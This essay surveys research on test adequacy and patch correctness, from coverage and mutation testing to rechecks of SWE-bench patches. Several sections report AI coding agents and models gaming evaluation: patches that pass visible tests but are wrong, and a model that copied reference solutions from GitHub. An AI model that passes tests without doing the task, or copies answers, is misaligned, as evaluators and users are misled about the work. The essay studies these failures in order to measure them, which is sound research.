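Larger test suites tend to run more code and catch more faults, so coverage and fault detection may rise together only because both increase with the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size. They drew random suites from the developers' own tests for five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. The suites had 3, 10, 30, 100 or more tests, with 1,000 suites of each size for each program and 31,000 in all. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

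When suite size was ignored, coverage predicted the share of mutants killed very well, with Kendall's τ between 0.79 and 0.95. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower, but how much lower depended on the program. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, and to about zero for Joda Time, a date library.

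Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured how thoroughly each suite tested the code it ran, using the share of mutants in that code that the suite killed. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and this share was generally low. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even when size was ignored, so suites that ran more code tended to kill a smaller share of the mutants in it.

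Stricter criteria were no more informative, because suites with high statement coverage also had high branch coverage (τ = 0.92). Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but makes a poor target. They added that the aviation rule requiring full MC/DC coverage may raise costs without raising quality. The evidence for that is thin, because their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found that coverage helps mainly when it is near 100%.

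At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*. They compared many Java projects, each with its own complete suite, and found that statement coverage predicted mutation kills better than block, branch or path coverage did. Adding suite size to their statistical model did not improve the predictions. They argued that working developers seldom compare several suites for one program and usually need to judge the one they have.

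The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. A team whose suite covers 30% of the code has good reason to think the suite is weak, but a team choosing between two suites of 100 tests for the same program may learn little from which one covers more. People discussing the Inozemtseva paper online often missed this distinction, and the essay *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015) stressed in response that raw coverage had correlated closely with the mutation score.

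Both studies measured the quality of a test suite by the mutants it killed, so their results apply to real bugs only if mutants are a fair substitute for them.

### Do mutants resemble real faults?

Early support for using mutants in place of real faults came from little data. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, and that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. But only one of the eight programs they studied contained real faults, and it had 38 in about 6,000 lines of C. Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between killing mutants and detecting the real faults.

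In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues assembled a much larger collection of faults. They searched the histories of five Java programs for bug fixes and kept the 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that were identical except that one included a test that exposed the fault. If some mutant behaves like the fault, the extra test should kill a mutant that the other tests missed.

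The extra tests killed new mutants for 73% of the faults. This was partly due to coverage, because a test that runs new code will usually kill mutants there. Of the extra tests that ran new statements, 94% killed new mutants, 28 on average. Of those that ran no new statements, 59% killed new mutants, but only two on average. Measuring coverage alone would have missed most of the improvements, since it rose in only 46% of the pairs of test suites.

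Just and colleagues examined the other 95 faults by hand. For 32 of them, a stronger or new operator could have produced a suitable mutant, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type. For the remaining 63, more than one in six of all the faults, they could not think of a practical operator. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm, and the fix was to modify or rewrite it. In seven, the fix was to delete code.

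Other faults involved the limits of computer arithmetic. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking `u * v == 0`. But a product too large for the computer's number format can wrap round to zero. With 32-bit integers, for example, 65,536 × 65,536 gives 0. The fix checks each number separately, and no routine one-symbol change to the corrected code recreates the mistake.

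One of the operators that Just and colleagues proposed replaces a call to a conversion function with the call's argument, because programmers sometimes forget to convert a value. In Django's reference patch, it would change `str(passwd)` to `passwd`, which is the error in the 25 AI-generated patches. Django's tests use three text passwords and would still pass with this mutant. A developer who investigated why would see that the suite needs a password of another type.

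Just and colleagues also tested whether the overall mutation score predicts fault detection. Using 35,141 machine-generated suites, they compared the suites that detected each fault with those that did not. Even when they counted only mutants in code that both suites in a pair ran, the suite that detected the fault was likely to have the higher score. The average probability of this ranged from 66% to 81% across the programs. The score also correlated with fault detection more strongly than statement coverage did, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five programs.

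### The dispute over suite size

Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for the number of tests in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* They used 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from C programs such as `grep` and `make`. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with machine-generated ones and drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 sizes.

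Papadakis and colleagues found that most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed. They concluded that much of the apparent link comes from suite size, and that using mutants in place of real faults in experiments can be problematic.

But among suites of equal size, those with the top 10% of scores were more likely than the average suite to detect the fault. The difference was statistically significant for 60% of the Java faults, where it averaged 11 percentage points, and for 87% of the C faults, where it averaged 46 points.

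Papadakis and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the small number of relevant mutants. For half of the faults, at least one mutant failed almost the same tests as the fault, with a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1. Yet only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. A suite can therefore raise its score substantially by killing mutants unrelated to a given bug. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* also found that close matches are a minority. It compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, using a scale based on how many tests failed and why, and classed 9.92% of the mutants as strongly coupled to a fault.

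Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, objected to the fixed-size method itself. The team included Gopinath, Just and Holmes, who had each co-written an earlier paper in the dispute, but nobody from the Papadakis team. They objected, among other things, that developers do not write tests to reach a certain number, so random suites of fixed size are a poor model of real ones.

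Another objection is mathematical. A suite either detects a fault or does not, and a correlation with a yes/no outcome has a ceiling below 1. If a share *p* of the suites detect the fault and the mutation scores are normally distributed, the highest possible Pearson correlation is

*r*max = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1−*p*)),

where *z* is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The ceiling is about 0.80 when half of the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

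Many of the samples were far more lopsided than that. For one fault in a JavaScript compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests expose it. A random suite with a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23, which limits the correlation to at most 0.56. For a fault in a charting library, 42% of the tests expose it, so practically every suite detects it. When every suite detects a fault, Chen and colleagues record the correlation as zero, and it would be zero even for perfect mutants. At 11 of the 20 suite sizes, the share of suites that detected the fault was below 10% or above 90% in most cases.

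The figures of 0.05 to 0.20 therefore understate how informative mutants are. The ceiling does not apply to the results of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured a mutation score rather than a yes-or-no outcome. It also does not undermine the finding that the highest-scoring suites detect more faults, although that comparison can also show only a small benefit when nearly every suite succeeds.

Chen and colleagues then compared the criteria in a way closer to how developers might use them. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it ran new code or, in another version of the simulation, killed a new mutant. They did this 100 times for each of 231 faults and compared suites with equal numbers of tests. Until coverage was complete, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants, and both beat random choice. The best strategy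 at every stage was to use coverage until it was complete and then switch to mutants.

### Google, Meta and mutants written by language models

Chen and colleagues note that Google's mutation testing works in a similar way and that the company chose its approach for practicality and efficiency. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle for any large company, because the basic method reruns the test suite for every mutant. Measuring coverage takes much less computation, and it also shows where mutation would be pointless, since no test can kill a mutant in code that the suite never runs.

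Language models can produce fewer but more relevant mutants. A model can read the code and introduce a mistake that a programmer might make, whereas a mutation operator changes symbols without regard to the program's purpose. Harman and colleagues at Meta (2025) used models in this way to generate tests aimed at particular faults. Yu and colleagues extended the idea to whole patches in SWE-ABS, where a model writes faulty variants of the reference patch that still pass the existing tests.

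*Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* points out that many studies judge artificial faults by how closely their code resembles that of real faults, and questions whether this resemblance makes them suitable for assessing tests. To be suitable, they need to behave like real faults, even if their code looks different. For whole-number totals, `total > 50` and `total >= 51` look different but are the same fault, so the same tests expose them. Showing that model-written mutants are more realistic therefore requires checking how often they fail the same tests as real bugs, as Papadakis and colleagues did for mutants made by operators.

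Killing such mutants is also weak evidence that a model's tests are good if the same model wrote the mutants. A model that does not account for passwords being treated as numbers will probably neither introduce that fault nor test for it.

### What a mutation score can support

Mutation testing gives its strongest evidence when an incorrect mutant passes every test, which proves that the suite has a gap and shows where it is. The mutation score is also a reasonable way to compare two suites for the same program, if the tool and mutation operators are the same. In the experiments with real faults, higher scores went with better fault detection, though often only slightly.

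A suite with a mutation score of 90% can pass more than 10% of incorrect patches. Most mutants are unrelated to any particular bug, and patch authors usually do some testing before they submit. If an author runs the full suite and discards every version that fails, every remaining incorrect patch will pass, whatever the mutation score.

Even a mutation score of 100% means only that the suite killed the mutants the tool made. After the fix to the delivery function, the four tests kill all five non-equivalent mutants. If the tool had also changed 50 to 49, that mutant would have survived, because no test has a member who spends 49. If the programmer had forgotten a shop rule about overseas addresses, no mutant of the existing code would reveal the omission.

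A test suite can also get a high mutation score when its expected results are wrong. Suppose the programmer had copied the faulty program's output into the new test instead of looking up the shop's rule, so that the test expected a member who spends exactly 50 to pay 5. That test would also kill the `>=` mutant and bring the score to 100%, but it would fail once someone fixed the bug. Test generators that record a program's current behaviour can produce many such tests.

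Overly strict tests can also raise the mutation score, even though they reject some correct changes. The scikit-learn test that requires specific wording in a deprecation warning, for example, would kill any mutant that changed that wording.

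## Experiments that judge patches with tests held back from their author

An author who can see the tests can keep changing a patch until it passes them, whether or not it is correct. Researchers therefore often use one test suite to guide the search for a patch and a second, hidden from the author, to judge the result. Machine-learning researchers separate training data from held-out data for the same reason. Their term "overfitting" also describes a patch that passes the tests used to guide it but fails others that a correct patch would pass. Some studies use human judges instead of, or alongside, a second suite. Both methods let researchers estimate how many passing patches are wrong, which coverage and mutation scores can't measure.

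### GenProg and Kali

GenProg, a prominent repair program of the early 2010s, starts from a faulty C program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It randomly deletes statements or copies in others from elsewhere in the program, then keeps and recombines the variants that pass the most tests until one passes them all. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software.

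In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the tests on the 414 reported patches, and only 110 passed. Mistakes in the testing scripts had let the other 304 through. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and ignored its output. For the PHP language, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a pass.

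Only 5 of the 110 plausible patches (those that passed the tests) were correct, and they fixed 2 of the 105 defects. Qi and colleagues judged the patches by reading them in context. For each wrong patch, they also had a test that the patch failed and the developers' version passed.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to removing functionality. Such a patch passes the tests when one test triggers a fault in some feature and no other test needs that feature. In libtiff, for example, a badly written check against integer overflow rejected valid input. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let remote attackers run their own code.

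Qi and colleagues built Kali to find out how much GenProg's elaborate search contributed. Kali can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or making a function return early. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2.

Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely express the right fix. A later tool's edits could correctly repair 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's edits could express only 3 of those repairs.

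### Overfitting in student programs

For *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) ran a controlled version of the experiment. They needed programs with two independent and thorough test suites, and found them in a first-year programming course. Students had submitted 998 distinct faulty versions of six small C programs, whose model solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor had written one suite for each program from the assignment's requirements. The researchers created a second suite that covered every branch of the model solution, mostly using KLEE, a tool that analyses code and generates tests to cover it.

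GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, used the instructor's tests to generate patches, which were then run on the held-out KLEE tests. GenProg produced a patch for 60% of the programs it attempted. The median patch from either tool passed all the instructor's tests but only 75% of the KLEE tests, so at least half of the patches were wrong.

Smith and colleagues then gave the tools only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the instructor's tests, and the patches passed fewer held-out tests. The origin of the tests also had a large effect. The patches did much worse when the researchers swapped the suites, using the KLEE tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to judge it.

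For example, one student's program was meant to return the median of three numbers but failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Several of the KLEE suite's six tests repeat a number, as in (0, 0, 1), and only one, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first. The median in that test is the third number, so all six tests passed after GenProg added a rule that amounts to "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". But for (6, 2, 8) the patched program returns 8 instead of 6, and it passes only five of the instructor's seven tests, down from six before the patch. The KLEE suite covered every branch of the model solution, but GenProg was editing the student's program, which had different weak points.

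When programs already passed most of their tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. Smith and colleagues tried trimming patches to their essential edits, which did not reduce overfitting, and letting several patches vote on each answer, which helped at most slightly. The students' own final versions also overfitted, although the students had seen only how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, not the tests themselves. The difference between the students' versions and the tools' patches was not statistically significant.

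### Held-out tests compared with human judgement

Held-out tests can be wrong in both directions too, and later researchers measured how often by comparing generated tests with human verdicts.

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) tested 638 patches that 14 repair tools had produced for Java bugs. Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of them wrong and 257 correct. Two test generators ran the human-fixed programs and recorded their behaviour as the expected results, which gave about 4.5 million tests. A patch counted as wrong if it failed any of them.

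The tests caught 274 (72%) of the 381 patches that people had labelled wrong and missed the other 107. They also rejected 16 patches labelled correct. Ye and colleagues found that people had mislabelled ten of these and that the tests were mistaken about the other six. Some of these false alarms came from inputs the code was never meant to accept, and three came from optimizations or flaws in the human patch.

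These figures show how far a held-out suite can understate the problem. If a share *w* of the passing patches are wrong, and the second suite catches a share *d* of those and wrongly fails a share *r* of the correct ones, the share of patches that fail it is

*wd* + (1−*w*)*r*.

If the held-out tests never fail a correct patch, the share of patches that fail them is a lower bound on the share that are wrong, because the tests may miss some wrong patches. In Ye and colleagues' data, the tests alone failed 290 of the 638 patches, or 45%. With ten labels corrected and the others assumed to be right, 391 patches were wrong, or 61%. Adding tests can catch more of the wrong patches, but any second suite is also finite, so researchers can't know that it catches them all.

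The share of wrong patches that tests catch also varies greatly between experiments. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches, with five developers judging each. For 152 of the patches, most of a patch's five judges called it wrong. Tests from two generators caught 27 and 31 of these, and 51 combined, about a third.

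The seven patches that both generators caught allow a rough estimate of the total, by the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two catches. If the generators had missed patches independently, there would have been about 27 × 31 / 7, or 120, wrong patches. The developers found 152, which suggests that some wrong patches were hard for both generators to catch.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review this evidence in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* and warn against attributing the gap between the two studies to any single cause. The studies used different patches and labels, allowed different amounts of time for generating tests, and treated crashes differently. Even on Ye and colleagues' 381 patches, one of the generators that Le and colleagues had used caught only 143.

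Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. In Le and colleagues' study, all five developers agreed on only 118 of the 189 patches. When the researchers asked dissenting developers to look again, without telling them that they had disagreed with the majority, five of the eight who replied changed their answer. Ye and colleagues describe one patch that three repair tools produced. One tool's developers labelled it correct, another's labelled it wrong, and the third's were unsure. Outside experts judged it wrong, but after Ye and colleagues discussed it with two of the teams, they agreed that it was correct.

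### Extra tests for contest programs and short functions

The same problem arises when language models write programs from scratch. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, where entrants submit programs to a server that runs hidden tests. To train and evaluate the system, its developers collected problems from the contest site Codeforces into a dataset called CodeContests. They also checked how often wrong programs passed the tests in this dataset and two others. From each dataset, they chose 50 problems for which one of their smaller models had written a program that passed the tests, and they examined one such program per problem by hand.

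| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing solutions that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after extra tests and filtering | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These figures are shares of the solutions that passed, so they also depend on the model. It was weak by today's standards and had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem.

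AlphaCode's developers made the extra tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing a number by one or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 human solutions known to be correct on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected result. They also dropped evaluation problems that had too few tests, and those where every test had the same answer, because a program could solve the latter by always printing that answer, such as "YES".

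The fall from 62% to 4% is large, but 4% of 50 is two solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The remedy was also less effective at catching slow programs. Contests set time limits, and catching a slow program usually takes a large input. Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so the dataset lacked many large inputs, and small changes to short inputs could not produce them.

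HumanEval, in the second row of the table, is a set of 164 short Python functions that a model must write from a description. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised its average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764 with a system called EvalPlus, which works as follows:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing tests, and proposes difficult inputs.
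2. A program makes many variations of each input according to its type, for instance by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. Conditions that the researchers wrote for each task, such as "*n* must be positive", remove invalid inputs.
4. The reference solution and the model's solution run on the same inputs, and any difference counts as a failure.

One HumanEval task asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted them but then converted the result to a Python set, which does not guarantee any order. HumanEval's tests missed the error because small sets such as {2, 3, 4} happen to come out in ascending order. The EvalPlus tests include the numbers 6, 8 and 1, which do not come out in ascending order.

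Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on the enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, and scored each by pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. The largest drop from the original scores was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on *k*. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on HumanEval+. Most of the new tests were redundant, and a selection averaging 16 per task was nearly as effective as the full set.

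EvalPlus takes its expected results from one reference solution, whereas AlphaCode's developers required 30 solutions to agree. Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, and a wrong reference can make the new tests reject correct code. The drop in scores would then no longer be a strict lower bound on the number of wrong solutions.

MBPP, a set of Python tasks for entry-level programmers, was revised in the same way to create MBPP+. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes the original as having only a few tests per task, and the new version as checking unusual cases more rigorously. LiveCodeBench, a more recent benchmark of contest problems, records when each problem appeared, so evaluators can choose problems newer than a model's training data. This guards against memorized answers, but Wu and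 colleagues point out that a new problem can still have weak tests.

### What carries over to coding agents

Early repair tools such as GenProg had access to the tests that exposed the bug. SWE-bench withholds those tests. Martinez and Franch (2026) note in *What's in a Benchmark?* that this is closer to how developers work when a bug report arrives. A pass on SWE-bench is therefore better evidence that a patch is correct than a pass by GenProg was.

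Coding agents also write their own tests and use them to revise or choose patches. Wu and colleagues examined 33 studies and audits, covering early repair tools through current agents. For each, they recorded where the tests came from and who could see them, what behaviour they covered, what determined the expected results, whether the tests ran properly, and how disputed verdicts were settled. They count a test as visible if its results influenced the choice of patch, even when the agent never saw the test's code.

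Language models also overfit their patches to visible tests. In one experiment on 449 repository tasks, models wrote patches and a separate system generated tests from the issues. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the models revised their patches using the generated tests, 22 more patches from each model passed those tests, but only 8 more of Claude's and 9 more of GPT-4o's also passed the hidden tests. The share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests therefore rose to 26% for Claude and 36% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

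Generated tests may also reflect the agent's misreading of an issue, and trying many candidate patches adds to the risk that a wrong one passes. Wu and colleagues cite *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016), which studied two later repair tools and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. That ratio may not hold for current agents.

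More tests do not always produce more correct repairs. Tests added after the search can only reject patches, but tests added during the search also change which patches the tool finds and leave it less time to try other candidates. One method that checked for crashes and memory errors rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but building it into a repair tool led to only one more correctly fixed bug. Another filter, which compares how programs behave while they run, discarded correct patches along with wrong ones, so the number of cases in which a tool's top-ranked patch was correct fell from 176 to 127.

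The error rates of such filters also may not hold for patches from another repair tool. Researchers retested nine methods for spotting wrong patches on 1,988 patches from a different tool, and the methods based on similarity or machine learning did worse than before. A filter that works well on one-line edits by an old repair tool therefore needs retesting before anyone uses it on an agent's changes across several files.

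## Re-examining patches that passed SWE-bench

Since 2024, researchers have rechecked patches that SWE-bench and similar benchmarks had counted as solutions. They read the patches, compared them with the reference patch, or ran more tests. Their estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from 1% to 31%. For the agents that led SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and 2025, the best-supported estimates are between 10% and 20%.

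### Reading patches by hand

In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues examined 251 patches that had passed the tests in the full SWE-bench. The patches were written by SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, using GPT-4. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference patch, and the team settled disagreements by discussion.

SWE-Bench+ classifies 32 patches as incorrect and 37 as incomplete, and finds 9 more that changed different files or functions from the reference patch. It attributes all 78, or 31% of the patches, to weak tests. The 9 are the least certain to be wrong, because developers can often fix a bug in more than one place. Without them, the figure is 27%.

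At least one of these verdicts looks mistaken. The task was to add a way to go through a Django set in reverse order. Aleithan and colleagues call the agent's patch incorrect because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the reference patch reverses the dictionary itself. But reversing a Python dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so both patches should give the same result.

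Aleithan and colleagues classified another 82 patches as "solution leak" because the issue or the comments below it contained the fix. When they removed these as well, SWE-agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. The leaks are a reason to doubt the agent's skill, but a patch that copies a correct solution is still correct, so leaks shouldn't be counted as wrong patches.

It is also doubtful that the agent saw all the leaked solutions. Aleithan and colleagues state that models receive the comments, which the dataset stores as "hints", but in the standard setup that Jimenez and colleagues described, a model receives only the issue text and the repository. If SWE-agent ran that way, it could have copied only solutions that appeared in the issue text. At least one SymPy issue did contain the exact code, but the count of 82 combines solutions leaked in issues with those leaked in comments.

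A later benchmark provides firmer evidence of copying. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When access to GitHub was blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

### Comparing each patch with the reference patch

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They began by running all the developers' tests, including those in files that SWE-bench skips. They ignored unstable tests and tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces.

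Of the 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passes. This percentage is the study's most quoted figure. The abstract describes it as a share of "all patches", but it is a share of only those that had passed. The 68 failures are 4.5% of the agents' 1,500 attempts. The figure also leaves out any wrong patch that the developers' tests would miss, so it is not an estimate of how many passing patches are wrong.

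To find those, Wang and colleagues used differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and looks for different results. Their tool, PatchDiff, works as follows:

1. It runs the existing tests on both versions and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code.
2. It picks up to ten of these functions and gives a language model the two patches and the surrounding code.
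3. The model writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each version and discards those with unstable results.

One SymPy issue reported that creating a point with evaluation turned off crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even though the coordinates were real numbers. An agent fixed the crash by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. PatchDiff's test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, which SymPy correctly rejects with the reference patch but accepts with the agent's patch.

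PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand, using the issue, the code and the test results. They classed 22 as wrong and 4 as correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In one undecided case, a user wanted to save a Matplotlib figure to a file without getting an error. Both patches allow this, but only the reference patch keeps the figure's drawing canvas accessible after the figure is reloaded. The issue does not mention the canvas.

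If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests even though PatchDiff had found no difference. Including these, an estimated 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which would lower the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. In the sample, 21 patches differed because they did something extra, and 4 because they left something out. A test written only for the reported bug will often miss errors caused by extra changes or breakage elsewhere.

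### Adding tests to the benchmark

Another approach is to write better tests and run them on every passing patch. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to choose where in a project's test files to add tests and then write them. When the reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results on the new tests, two of the researchers reviewed the case to decide whether the original tests were too weak.

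In the plotting library seaborn, for example, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. In the original test, values were missing from the same rows of both columns, *x* and *y*. An agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately, which works in that case. In a new test with one value missing, from *x* only, the patch produced columns of different lengths and raised an error.

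Yu, Zhu and colleagues checked agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. They found 345 passing patches that should have failed, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. The new tests caught some of these, and others had passed because of errors in SWE-bench's grading. The grading program sometimes mistook a comment in the test log, such as "Regression for #9362", for the name of a test. After the team corrected the program and its lists of required tests, 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that had previously passed now failed, including some that the new tests also caught.

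The new tests alone rejected 170 of 599 passing patches (28%) on Lite and 92 of 584 (16%) on Verified. These patches came only from tasks where the team had found weak tests, 23 on Lite and 26 on Verified, so the rates do not apply to passing patches in general.

SWE-ABS, a later system by a team with the same first author, found far more. It uses GPT-5 in two stages:

1. **Coverage.** The model reads the issue, the reference patch and its tests, and writes new tests. It rewrites any that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any that no test runs.
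2. **Plausible wrong patches.** The model alters the reference patch to create faulty versions that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each version behaves like the reference patch. If a faulty version passes the new tests as well, the model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent version fails, the model loosens the tests responsible.

One task concerned a data format in which "NO" marks a missing value, regardless of capitalization. A faulty version accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the existing tests covered only the first two. To check the models' votes, people labelled 100 of the altered patches themselves and agreed with the models on 98.

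Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

The model's first tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for unvisited lines raised this only to 198, while tests based on the plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. As in the mutation experiments, tests often ran a faulty line without revealing the fault.

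Yu, Cao and colleagues also tested 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, where the leading agent had solved only 45.89%. Pro's original tests were no stronger than Verified's. On 97 of the 150 tasks, the new tests rejected patches that had passed the original tests, and scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

### When the new tests are wrong

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the SWE-ABS tests for all 500 tasks by hand to check whether the tests reject valid alternatives to the reference patch. On 53 tasks, they found tests that enforced incidental choices in the reference patch. One issue, for instance, was that the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying binary data. The reference patch fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test required that limit, which was not part of the issue.

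The team revised or removed these tests before reaching the figure of 2,184. Ignoring every rejection on the 53 tasks would leave 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks and does not show what share of correct patches the tests reject.

The researchers also read 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for valid alternatives, so their sorting is weak evidence that all 100 were wrong. The type-mismatch category includes the Django password patches, which are wrong mainly by comparison with the reference patch.

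Failing a stronger test suite does not always mean a program is wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Zhang examined 2,821 cases in which a small model's program passed the original tests for a short MBPP exercise but failed the extra tests in MBPP+. Only 48% of the cases were verified as real errors under human-reviewed rules. MBPP exercises are much simpler than SWE-bench tasks, so the percentage may not apply to SWE-bench.

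Language models also write many faulty tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model for tests to block particular wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patch because of mistakes such as a wrong import or an assertion that contradicted the documentation. Another model judged whether a test would block a wrong patch. Running the test could settle 61 of the cases where it answered yes, and it was right in only 31 of them.

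In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on a larger scale. They collected 82,579 agent patches for 619 tasks; 27,749 of the patches passed the official tests and 54,830 failed. They had 12 combinations of model and coding agent write test suites for the tasks, and compared those suites' verdicts with the official ones.

GPT-5.6-sol produced the best suites overall. On an average task, they rejected 88.6% of the patches that had failed the official tests, but accepted only 50.2% of those that had passed. Claude Opus 4.8's suites were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% and accepting 76.5%. Lu and colleagues also found that on 9.21% of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's suite rejected the unfixed code, accepted the reference patch and gave every other patch the same result as the official tests.

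That last standard is strict, because a task has about 133 patches on average and a single disagreement fails the task. The researchers had also left out tasks on which models consistently reproduced the bug. "Correct" means only that a patch passed the official tests, although they had screened out tasks whose tests looked weak or too specific.

Some disagreements between generated and official tests have no clear right answer. One task concerned the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. A generated test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue doesn't specify whether the order matters or whether an empty setting should cause an error.

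SWE-ABS and UTBoost should do better than these suites because they check their tests against the reference patch and people review the results. But the Caddy test also passed with the reference patch, so that check alone would not have removed it.

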